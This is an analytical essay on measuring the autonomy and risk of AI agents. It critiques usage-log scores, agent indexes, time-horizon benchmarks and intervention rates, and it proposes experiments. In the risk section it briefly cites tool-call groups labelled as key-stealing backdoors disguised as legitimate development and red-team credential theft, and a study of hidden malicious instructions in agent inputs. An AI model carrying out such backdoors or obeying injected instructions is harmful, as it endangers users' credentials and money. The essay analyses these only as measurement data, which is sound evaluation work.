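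### Measures that do not need usage logs

Some researchers assess autonomy without access to a provider's logs. Their methods are useful for comparison because they are less likely to share the errors of a model reading a transcript.

The most concrete method is to inspect the code that runs an agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues examined ten applications of AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers rated each application on five attributes, each with three levels. The last column of the table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and works for more than two raters.

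| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the local machine | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed way | Agents interact with no set end | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents never consult the user | 0.65 |
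| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | No logs | 0.47 |

The overall kappa was 0.64, but the five separate values average only 0.54. Pooling the ratings probably raised the overall kappa because typical ratings differed between attributes. Eight of the ten applications received the top rating for actions, and none did for observability. Raters could agree on that broad pattern while disagreeing about particular applications.

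Code inspection works well when the code contains an explicit setting. AutoGen, for example, lets developers set an agent to ask for human input always, only about when to stop, or never. Inspection is harder when an application has one agent that talks to the user and several others that work without consulting anyone. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval for each mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on which actions need approval, a distinction their levels do not capture.

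The first two attributes concern what an agent can affect, which is closer to what Feng and colleagues call agency. An application with powerful tools and close supervision might therefore receive a middling total, even though a rater reading its logs would give it a low autonomy score. Comparing the scores with the human-in-the-loop ratings alone would be a fairer test.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) used the five user-role levels to describe 30 widely used agents, including Claude Code. It relied on public information, such as documentation and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. Many agents covered several levels. ChatGPT Agent, for example, ranged from level 2 to 4. On business platforms, users typically built an agent at level 1 or 2, and the finished agent often ran at level 3 to 5.

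A range describes such products better than a single level, but it makes comparison harder. To correlate the Index with usage data, someone would have to choose a level for each product or find out which modes people use. The Index also included only agents that reached at least level 2, and leaving out the least autonomous agents would tend to lower the correlation with any other measure.

The annotations seem careful overall. Another annotator reviewed every entry, and the team had to resolve discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 fields. But those fields include factual matters such as release dates and prices, so the low rate is weak evidence of how well two people would agree on an autonomy level.

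Feng and colleagues propose a test in which a user helps an agent with test tasks as little as possible. The idea is still at an early stage, but the test would provide evidence of how much help an agent needs, which neither code nor documents can provide.

Even a perfect version of this test might not agree with usage logs, because users may give an agent more help than it needs. Anthropic believes they do, and calls the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they exercise a "deployment overhang". A low correlation between the two measures could therefore mean that users are cautious, not that either measure is wrong. Researchers would have to say beforehand how strong a correlation they expect.

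*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) uses a broader idea of autonomy that includes whether a system starts work unprompted. It scores seven dimensions from 0 to 5, including persistence over time, social agency and goal formation. Each system is scored twice, once for its behaviour while working for a user and once for its behaviour while idle. To earn a 4 for idle behaviour, it must remain active without any prompt, schedule or outside event to trigger it.

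Claude Code scored 2.29 while working and 0.57 while idle. Manus, another task agent, scored 2.43 while working, only one level higher than Claude Code on one dimension. Airi, a companion system that Presgraves develops, had the highest scores, 3.71 and 3.86.

Presgraves discloses this conflict of interest, but its effect on the result is hard to isolate because he was the only rater. He also had about eleven months of interaction with Airi, while he scored the other five systems mainly from documentation. Airi's lead could come from the system, the richer evidence or the rater. Distinguishing these explanations would require several independent raters with the same evidence for every system.

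Nobody appears to have applied any of these instruments to a set of agents that also have log-based autonomy scores. Claude Code is the closest case, since it appears in the Index, Presgraves's study and Anthropic's usage data. But a correlation needs more than one agent, and the scores from 1 to 10 come from API calls, not from Claude Code. Codex appears in both the Index and OpenAI's usage study, but adding it would give only two agents, and a correlation across two agents is always perfect or undefined.

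The AutoGen applications would be a good starting point, because researchers could run all ten on the same tasks and have a model rate the logs. With only ten applications, however, a correlation of 0.60 between these ratings and those from code inspection would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.89. With 50 agents, the interval would be about 0.39 to 0.75. Testing each application under several settings would provide more data, though results from one application under different settings are less informative than results from separate agents.

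### Whether autonomy predicts outcomes

A measure can also gain support by predicting something it does not directly measure. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting platform. They grouped AI coding tools into three classes: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; synchronous agents, which work while the developer supervises; and asynchronous agents, which carry out a whole task on their own.

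The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier who never adopted one, and compared how the two changed. The table shows the estimated percentage increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for others to review and accept changes, and a release is a published version of the software.

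| Tool | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 35.9 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| Synchronous agents, pooled | 109.1 | 65.5 | 20.3 |
| Claude Code | 199.2 | 145.5 | 29.2 |
| GitHub's synchronous agent | 42.7 | 21.4 | 1.3 |
| Codex, synchronous use | 94.3 | 61.8 | 0.2 |
| Asynchronous agents, pooled | 33.6 | 71.8 | Not estimated |

The last row counts only work by the agents themselves, which is in addition to the synchronous effect. The 33.6 per cent does not mean that asynchronous agents are less useful than supervised ones.

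Synchronous agents raised commits by about three times as much as autocomplete did, so a tool's class predicts some of its effect. But the effect varies widely among products in the same class. The estimate for Claude Code is more than four times that for GitHub's synchronous agent, whose effect is statistically indistinguishable from that of autocomplete. Demirer and colleagues point out that different kinds of developers may have adopted each product, so the estimates can't be used to rank the tools.

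The classes differ in model capability as well as autonomy. The autocomplete data come from 2022 and the agent data from 2025, when the underlying models were much more capable. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the estimated effect rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, although the tool stayed in the same class. A measure of capability might have predicted this increase better than a measure of autonomy.

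Demirer and colleagues note that Claude Code and Codex can each fall into either class, depending on the task and how closely someone supervises it. This fits Anthropic's view that autonomy is a property of a deployment, so researchers would need to classify individual sessions to test the prediction properly.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, compared two of its products on matched tasks. According to Johnston and colleagues, the more autonomous product did substantially more work for users, finished sooner and widened the range of tasks users attempted. Matching rules out different tasks as an explanation, but the products may still differ in ways other than autonomy, such as the tools they offer.

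Predicting higher output is also a doubtful test of an autonomy measure, because a capable agent could greatly increase output under close supervision. If autonomy means working with less human involvement, a measure of it should be better at predicting which mistakes people miss. SWE-chat offers some evidence of this. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security check on committed code and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything.

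The agent's cost did not follow the same order. The median per 100 committed lines was $2.71 for vibe coding, $0.92 for shared work and $1.33 when people wrote all the code. Developers may choose vibe coding for quick prototypes, where they care less about security. A stronger test would compare similar projects and directly measure who made the decisions, since the share of code an agent writes is only loosely related to how much people steer it.

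Nobody can yet run that kind of test on Anthropic's API scores. To find out whether trades scored 9 go wrong more often than trades scored 5, researchers would need to know what happened after each order, but Anthropic cannot tell from its logs whether the orders were real.

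## Whether autonomy is distinct from complexity, capability and skill

The average score of 7.7 for cryptocurrency trades may reflect something other than the agents' independence. Traders may have handed over whole jobs that left little to decide. The tasks may also have been long, the model capable or the users skilled. In real use, all of these probably correlate with autonomy, since people tend to give more latitude to a model that rarely fails. A correlation with one of them therefore doesn't discredit the score, but the score would be doubtful if it changed with one of them while the agent's latitude stayed the same.

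A partial correlation gives a rough test. Let S be the autonomy score, L an independent measure of latitude and C the complexity of the task. Then

r_SL·C = (r_SL − r_SC·r_LC) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_LC²))

is the correlation between score and latitude among tasks of equal complexity. Suppose the score correlates 0.50 with latitude and 0.60 with complexity, and latitude and complexity correlate 0.70. The partial correlation is only 0.14, so a respectable 0.50 would mostly reflect complexity. Anthropic's main texts contain no correlations of this kind, and most of the available evidence consists of differences between averages.

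### Automation

The French translation example in the January index distinguishes automation from autonomy in principle, and Anthropic's data seem to distinguish them too. API exchanges were directive twice as often as Claude.ai conversations but scored lower for autonomy. If the autonomy item measured only automation, the API exchanges should have scored higher.

Using single exchanges for the API could produce both halves of this pattern, because one prompt and one response can't include the back-and-forth that would keep them from being classed as directive. Suppose someone asks Claude for a market report, lets it choose the structure, and then requests four rounds of changes, one of which is to make the headings blue. A rater who saw the whole conversation would probably call it collaborative and give it a fairly high autonomy score, but a rater who saw only the request about the headings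 would call it directive and give it a low score.

The other measures in the index help a little in choosing between these explanations. The table shows the contrast between platforms alongside a contrast within Claude.ai between requests about software development and requests about managing one's personal life.

| | Claude.ai | API | Software development | Personal life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (1 to 5) | Higher | Lower | About 3.5 | About 3.5 |
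| Estimated time for a person alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Estimated time for a person with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | About 15 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Success, as rated by Claude | 67% | 49% | 61% | 78% |

Task length alone does not explain the autonomy scores. The tasks differ in length by about an hour and a half in both contrasts, but autonomy differs only between the platforms. Success doesn't explain the scores either, since personal requests succeed more often than software requests but have the same autonomy score. Only the row for the time a person spends working with Claude matches the autonomy scores, and that time probably depends on how much conversation the rater sees. Two contrasts are far too few to establish a pattern, but these results are what we would expect if cutting API sessions into single exchanges lowered their scores.

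Comparisons between countries don't clearly separate autonomy from automation. Countries that use Claude more per person have shorter tasks, less autonomy and more collaborative use, so autonomy and automation are both lower there, whereas between the platforms they move in opposite directions. National averages may not reflect individual behavior, and Anthropic found no significant relation between usage and autonomy across US states.

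The best evidence would come from complete Claude.ai conversations. If the item measures something other than automation, directive conversations should include many low scores, for tasks such as translation, and many high scores, for requests such as planning a whole holiday. Anthropic could let readers check this by publishing the distribution of autonomy scores for each type of interaction.

The item may also barely distinguish between conversations at all. Software development and personal life management differ in almost every other respect Anthropic measured. Software prompts take about 13.8 years of education to understand and personal ones just over nine, and 64 per cent of software requests are for work, against 17 per cent of personal ones. Their equal autonomy scores could reflect equal latitude, or a rater that gives nearly every conversation a 3 or a 4.

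To tell these apart, Anthropic would need to report how much scores vary between kinds of request. If the scores of single conversations had a standard deviation of 1 and the averages for different kinds of request had a standard deviation of 0.1, the kind of request would account for only 1 per cent of the variance. The item might still distinguish conversations of the same kind, but it would be little use for comparing occupations or industries. Translation requests offer a simple check, since Anthropic itself gives them as an example of low autonomy. The item would fail this check if they also averaged about 3.5.

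### Complexity

Human involvement on the API falls from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on highly complex ones, and Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence. Anthropic cannot check the second explanation on the API because it cannot measure how long API users have been using agents.

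The first explanation is largely arithmetic. Suppose a user sends one message during a small fix that takes four tool calls, and forty messages while an agent writes a compiler in 400 calls. The user has steered the compiler far more, but has sent only one message per ten calls, compared with one per four for the small fix. Sampling by tool call adds to the effect, because a long task supplies many calls made long after the user's last message. The effect on Anthropic's figures is milder, because its rater reads the earlier conversation and can count one message as involvement in many later calls.

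Counting by task reverses the pattern. In the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents need significant steering, especially as tasks become more complex. But a longer task also gives people more chances to intervene, so the share of tasks with an intervention could rise with length even if people supervised every task in the same way. If interventions came at a steady rate per hour of human-equivalent work, and half of all six-hour tasks had at least one, about 11 per cent of one-hour tasks would have at least one.

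So Anthropic's figures make complex work look less supervised and OpenAI's make it look more supervised, and the same behaviour could produce both.

The frequency of Claude's clarifying questions has a similar problem. In Claude Code, Claude asks them more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But if Claude had a constant 0.5 per cent chance of stopping to ask at each action, it would ask in 2.5 per cent of turns with five actions and 5.8 per cent of turns with twelve. The frequency would more than double even though Claude was no less certain at any step.

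In Anthropic's data, Claude's questions increase faster than users' interruptions as tasks get harder, which this arithmetic does not easily explain. If both only reflected the number of opportunities, they should grow by about the same factor. Claude may be responding to difficulty, although users may also stop watching during long turns. Some of the extra stops may have little to do with uncertainty. When Claude stops itself, it offers a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, but in 12 per cent it asks for missing credentials or access, and a complex project is likely to involve more systems that need a password.

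The complexity rating may partly measure autonomy. Anthropic's examples of highly complex tasks are writing a compiler and "autonomously finding zero-day exploits" (previously unknown security flaws). Claude rates complexity and human involvement from the same log. If it treats the absence of human involvement as a sign of complexity, the two ratings will be correlated even among equally hard tasks.

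Whether complexity should count as separate from autonomy depends on how autonomy is defined. Suppose a user makes three of the four decisions in a small fix and 300 of the 400 in a compiler. The agent makes one decision in the fix and 100 in the compiler, but its share is 25 per cent in both. If autonomy is the number of decisions an agent makes, complex tasks should score higher, and adjusting for complexity would remove real autonomy from the measure. If autonomy is the agent's share of the decisions, that difference in scores reflects something other than autonomy (construct-irrelevant variance). Anthropic doesn't specify which definition its February scale uses. Its June study uses shares, which are much easier to compare across tasks of different sizes.

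### Capability and the deployment overhang

Autonomy might simply rise with capability, since a more capable model can do more by itself. But Anthropic claims there is a deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, which implies that autonomy lags behind capability. Anthropic bases this claim mainly on two trends in Claude Code.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because it rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, Anthropic infers that capability was not the only cause. The inference is reasonable but not very strong. Even a sudden gain in capability could appear gradual, because Anthropic plotted a seven-day average and people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

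The later fall in run time is better evidence that run time and capability are different. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users doubled. Claude had presumably not become less capable. Anthropic suggests that part of the fall came from the new users and from people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Run time evidently depends on who is using the agent and for what, but the fall doesn't show how much more autonomy the model could have handled.

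In the other trend, interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell by 39 per cent between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as people granting more autonomy and getting better results. But users also intervene less when a model makes fewer mistakes, and the doubled success rate suggests that the model was making fewer. If so, autonomy was keeping up with capability, which is not an overhang. To demonstrate an overhang, Anthropic would need evidence that staff could have intervened less at the time without losing quality.

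Anthropic also compares its figures with a well-known measure of capability, the time horizon published by METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The usual calculation fits a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at five hours and an illustrative b of 0.6, the model succeeds on half of five-hour tasks, but it reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of about 30 minutes.

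In February 2026, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile of turn duration was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against dividing one by the other to conclude that people used a seventh of the available autonomy, because the horizon measures the difficulty of a task and turn duration measures how long the agent runs. A model might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes. Anthropic's fast mode, which generates output 2.5 times as quickly, could shorten a 40-minute turn to 16 minutes without changing the task or the user's supervision. Anthropic's main text still suggests that the two measures together indicate an overhang, although a footnote disclaims any inference from one to the other.

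It is easy to confuse how long a task would take a person with how long it takes an agent. OpenAI sorted its September figures by the time a person would need, but Fortune (2026) described the longest tasks as ones that "took agents between four and eight hours".

The February comparison is now largely out of date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite,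 and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. On the original plot, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. If autonomy in use only reflected capability, it should have risen at a similar pace.

Such a comparison would need a time horizon with a stable meaning, but the horizon has validity problems too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

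The human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon between about 5 and 28 hours. The trend in capability is therefore much more certain than the level, and the size of an overhang depends on the level.

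METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes people cautious about delegating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. The November update added some tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. A user who lets an agent write code alone but keeps control of what to build may be making good use of its abilities.

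### Completing a task without help

One OpenAI measure seems to combine the strengths of both approaches, because it counts real tasks that agents finished by themselves. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours without intervention, up from 23 per cent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

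This rate is useful for planning work, but it mixes autonomy with success. We can write it as

U = P(N) × P(S | N)

where U is the rate of unaided completion, P(N) is the share of tasks in which nobody intervenes, and P(S | N) is the success rate among those tasks. If researchers leave agents alone on half of all tasks and the agents succeed on 92 per cent of those, U is 46 per cent. It is also 46 per cent if researchers leave agents alone on 92 per cent of tasks and half of those succeed. The agents have far more autonomy in the second case.

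For the same reason, the doubling since March does not show that researchers gave agents more latitude. If they left agents alone on 80 per cent of tasks in both months, success on those tasks would have risen from about 29 to 58 per cent, and the whole increase would be due to capability. If success stayed at 58 per cent, the share of tasks without intervention must have doubled from 40 to 80 per cent. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the intervention and success rates separately. Even then, the intervention rate would not distinguish rescues of a failing agent from unnecessary suggestions by users, and only the rescues indicate a limit to what the agent can do.

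The size of the overhang depends heavily on such choices. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons predicted from benchmarks with horizons based on work inside two AI companies. He calculates that, at 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If the internal figures are closer to what agents can reliably do, much of the apparent overhang is ordinary prudence. But the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam uses OpenAI's November data, and if those data count any task with an intervention as a failure, needless interventions make the agents look less capable than they are.

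Failed tasks separate autonomy from capability more cleanly. An agent that works all night on its own authority and achieves nothing has still been highly autonomous. Anthropic's researchers could compare autonomy scores for successful and failed sessions in which users gave the same instructions and permissions. If the failed sessions scored lower, the scores would partly reflect competence.

### The user's skill

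In June, Anthropic had Claude rate each Claude Code user's expertise at their task on a five-level scale from novice to expert. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while a typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. If actions per prompt are a sign of autonomy, experts give Claude more than twice as much autonomy as novices do.

Much of this difference goes away when Anthropic compares similar sessions. After it controls for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each level of expertise adds 9 per cent to the number of actions and 13 per cent to the output. Compounded over the four steps from novice to expert, that is about 1.4 times as many actions, compared with 2.4 times before the controls, and about 1.6 times as much output, compared with 5.3 times. Both remaining effects are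 statistically significant, so experts still seem to get more work out of each prompt.

What remains may not be autonomy. Claude judges expertise from the same transcript that contains the actions, based on how precisely the user frames directions, what the user asks Claude to verify, and whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. A request to verify something directly causes more actions, since Claude has to run the tests. Precise directions can also lead to many actions while leaving Claude few decisions. An accountant who lists twelve reconciliation rules for a script may get twelve actions from one message after making nearly all the decisions. A user who often corrects Claude counts as more expert but also exercises more control.

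Skill is also different from experience with the product. In the finding that experienced users auto-approve more often, "experienced" means having completed many sessions. A lawyer in her first week with Claude Code can be an expert on the contracts she asks it to check, and a programmer with 750 sessions can be a novice in a new language. A study that measured only skill or only experience could attribute the effect of one to the other.

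If skilled users give agents more latitude because they know when it is safe, skill causes autonomy and should correlate with the autonomy score. Skill is a source of error only if the rater scores a session higher because the user sounds skilled, even though the agent had no more latitude. Usage data can't easily distinguish these cases because skilled users choose their own tasks, settings and wording all at once.

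### An experiment with permissions and instructions

An experiment can separate autonomy from complexity, capability and skill by giving the same task to the same model and changing only what the agent is allowed to decide. If developers can set autonomy independently of capability, as Feng and colleagues argue, a valid autonomy score should change when those permissions change.

Researchers could take a set of coding tasks and vary whether the user approves every action or uses auto-approve, and whether the instructions specify every step or only the goal. The results might look like this, with invented average scores.

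| | User approves every action | Auto-approve |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions dictate every step | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Instructions state only the goal | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Here auto-approve adds two points and open instructions add one, so the rater gives human presence twice as much weight as freedom to decide. The experiment would reveal these weights, which Anthropic leaves to Claude's general judgment. The top right cell resembles the routine health checks, where nobody is watching but the agent has little to decide. A high score there would suggest that the February scale mostly measures the absence of people.

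The researchers would then keep permissions and instructions constant and change the other quantities one at a time. They could use a stronger model, choose harder tasks, or rewrite an expert's messages in a novice's words without changing the requests. None of these changes should affect the score much. The harder tasks should have every step dictated. If only the goal were stated, a harder task would leave the agent more to decide, so a higher score would be correct.

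Latitude changes the log in other ways. An agent on auto-approve may take more actions, and the rater may only be responding to a longer log. To test for this, the researchers could also edit finished logs, adding or removing the user's approvals while leaving every action as it was. If the score changed with permissions in the live runs but not in the edited logs, it would depend more on the agent's behaviour or the log's length than on the permissions. Code inspection, the method of *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, does not depend on the log, so it could confirm that the settings differed as intended.

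The experiment does not need to be large. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a point at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With separate tasks in each condition, they would need about 142 logs per condition. If they ran the same tasks under both conditions, and the two scores for each task had a correlation of 0.5, they would need about 71 tasks.

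The same design could also test the deployment overhang if the volunteers did their own work. Researchers would randomly assign each session to auto-approve or step-by-step approval, and have people who did not know the setting judge the results. If the work on auto-approve were just as good, users who approve each step would be withholding autonomy that the model could handle. If it were worse, their caution would be justified, at least for those tasks.

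## What the risk scores measure

Claude's risk scores in the February study run from 1, for actions with no consequences if they go wrong, to 10, for actions that could cause substantial harm. The cryptocurrency trades averaged 2.2, which seems low given that the agents may be losing people's money.

### Harm if an action goes wrong

The scale is about the harm done if an action goes wrong, so it leaves out how likely the action is to go wrong. Most people mean both when they talk about risk. A rough formula for the harm to expect from an agent in a month is

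expected harm = N · p · s · (1 − u)

where N is the number of actions (the exposure), p is the probability that one goes wrong, s is the harm it then does, and u is the share of that harm that someone can undo.

One agent might place 10,000 orders a month, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £50 mistake on each. Another might place ten orders a month, with the same chance of a £5,000 mistake on each. If half of each loss is recoverable, the first agent will lose an average of £250 a month and the second £25. The second agent should still get the higher risk score, because each of its mistakes does more harm.

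Anthropic's score clearly includes s and, read literally, excludes p. A rater that sees only one call can't determine N. It is unclear whether the score includes u, because a rater could reasonably either give a lower score to an action that is easy to reverse or ignore reversibility.

Another rating scheme, in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), defines likelihood (certainly not, possible or likely) separately from severity (mild or severe). *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) combines similar terms into one safety label from 0 to 3, in which "likely mild risk" and "possible severe risk" both get a 1. An agent that often misfiles invoices could therefore get the same score as one that might wipe a database. The second paper's rater also has to lower the likelihood or severity when the user can fix the harm, so the score includes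 u too.

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents in risky situations, separates what an action does from five conditions that affect how bad it is: its scope, the vulnerability of the target, dependencies, oversight and reversibility.

Anthropic's own security team does consider p. Its reviewers first ask what content an agent reads that an attacker could have written or altered, according to *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's guide for heads of corporate security. If there is none, they treat the risk specific to agents as near zero. An agent that reads only trusted internal files would get a very different review from one with the same powers that reads the open web, though both could get the same score in the February study.

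### The published groups

Anthropic lists ten groups of tool calls with high average risk or autonomy. Here they are in order of risk.

| Group of tool calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors that steal API keys, disguised as legitimate development | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
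| Responding to fire emergencies and giving fire safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Red teaming: gaining extra privileges and stealing credentials | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Cryptocurrency trades | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Watching email and alerting operators to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Routine system health checks | 1.1 | 8.0 |

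It makes sense that health checks and meeting reminders rank near the bottom and reactive chemicals near the top. It is harder to see why fire emergencies score the same as bug fixes, since a mistake in a fire can kill someone. Many of the fire-emergency calls may only look up safety information, or Claude may have taken the emergencies for exercises. Claude may also have lowered the score because it thought a mistake unlikely, in which case the score partly reflects p.

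The trades are also difficult to judge because the averages don't show how much money was involved. A score of 2.2 is reasonable if the agents are trading a few pounds, but much too low if they are trading someone's savings.

The phrase "goes wrong" doesn't really fit the stolen keys. An API key lets software use a service, often at the owner's expense, and a backdoor that steals keys does its harm when it works as intended. If it fails, the keys stay safe, so a rater who took the phrase literally would give it a 1. Claude seems to have scored the harm a successful theft would do, or perhaps the malicious intent. The same scale therefore covers accidents in some groups and successful attacks in others.

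Many of these thefts probably never endangered anyone. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts are evaluations, and says several of the riskiest groups look like security tests, in which the keys are usually fake. If every call in the top group scored 6, but 80 per cent were tests with nothing at stake and so scored 1 for real consequences, the average for real consequences would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0, below the score for the trades. The 6.0 may fairly describe what the agents were trying to do, but it is poor evidence of how much danger they posed.

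The red-teaming group, whose full label includes "disguised as legitimate development", scored only 3.3. Claude may have recognised those calls as tests and given them lower risk scores for that reason. If so, a more realistic test of the same attack would score higher.

The group labels may also be exaggerated. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that labels from Anthropic Insights, its tool for grouping conversations, sometimes "assume the worst". The prompt for writing labels favours clear descriptions of harm, and a label can sound more severe than the typical conversation in its group. If the February labels are exaggerated in the same way, the top group in the table may contain a good deal of ordinary code for handling keys.

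The appendix describes a similar bias when Claude judges single conversations. If Claude has to find a problem, it finds one, however small. The February rater was less constrained, because it could answer 1 or decline to answer, but a tendency to look for problems could still raise the scores for work that sounds sensitive, such as retrieving medical records.

### Irreversible actions

Anthropic reports reversibility separately from the risk score. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

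This is a share of calls, and the share of tasks could be much larger. If every task took 125 calls and ended with an email to a customer, only 0.8 per cent of calls would be irreversible, even though every task would have an irreversible outcome. Coding agents also lower the percentage because they make many reversible edits.

Irreversible actions are so rare that even a small error rate can greatly distort their measured share. If Claude wrongly labelled one in 200 reversible actions as irreversible, those mistakes would account for about 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points. If it made no such mistakes but missed half of the irreversible actions, the true share would be 1.6 per cent.

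Whether an action can be undone does not determine how much harm it does. Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but a wrong one usually does little harm. A bad update to a hospital's website may be easy to roll back, yet patients could miss appointments in the hour before someone does. Reading data can also be irreversible. If an agent shows a medical record to the wrong person, deleting the message will not make that person forget it. A rater that checks only for changes to files and accounts would miss this.

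### Risk plotted against autonomy

Anthropic plots the average risk of each group against its average autonomy. Most groups have low risk, while autonomy varies more widely. The corner where both are high is "sparsely populated but not empty". This does not necessarily mean that agents rarely take dangerous actions on their own.

Risk and autonomy are negatively correlated across the ten groups in the table (−0.47), but this may be because of how Anthropic chose the groups. It picked groups that were high on one scale or the other, and leaving out groups that are low on both tends to produce a negative correlation even when there is none in the full data. The correlation also depends heavily on the stolen keys group, which probably consists largely of tests. Without that group, it is −0.86.

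The full plot avoids this problem but still shows only averages. For risk R and autonomy A, the covariance across single calls has two parts:

Cov(R, A) = Cov(group means of R and A) + average Cov(R, A) within groups

with groups weighted by size. The plot gives information only about the first part.

Suppose that in a group of 100 calls, 5 score 9 on both scales and the other 95 score 1 for risk and 4 for autonomy. The group averages 1.4 for risk and 4.25 for autonomy, so it would be plotted among the harmless groups and the five dangerous calls would be hidden. If every group had this mix, all the points would coincide and the plot would show no relation between risk and autonomy. Yet the correlation across individual calls would be 1, and a sample of a million would contain 50,000 calls that scored 9 on both scales.

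The average does limit how many dangerous calls a group can hide. Since no score is below 1, the share of calls that score at least t cannot exceed

(m − 1) / (t − 1)

where m is the group's average. With an average of 1.4, at most 5 per cent of calls can score 9 or more, so the example is the worst case. For the health checks the limit is about 1 per cent, but for the trades it is 15 per cent and for the medical records over 42 per cent. The true shares may be far lower.

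Anthropic acknowledges that its averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier". It could largely solve this problem by publishing a ten-by-ten table of the number of calls with each combination of scores. The table would not reveal what any customer was doing, although Anthropic might have to merge cells with very few calls.

Tests of agents show that this kind of loss happens in practice. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades what agents do when someone hides malicious instructions in material the agents read. One defence lowered the share of attacks that succeeded but made the worst outcomes more severe, so it would have looked like an improvement to someone who checked only the success rate.

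Averaging can also hide danger within a single agent's assessment. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* gives a hypothetical tool-using agent an average score of 2.08 across several aspects of risk, but still classes it as high risk because it scores 3 for how many systems it can reach and for the routes by which data could leak. Letting individual high scores override the average produces more false alarms, but it keeps mild weaknesses from masking a serious one.

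### When one rater gives both scores

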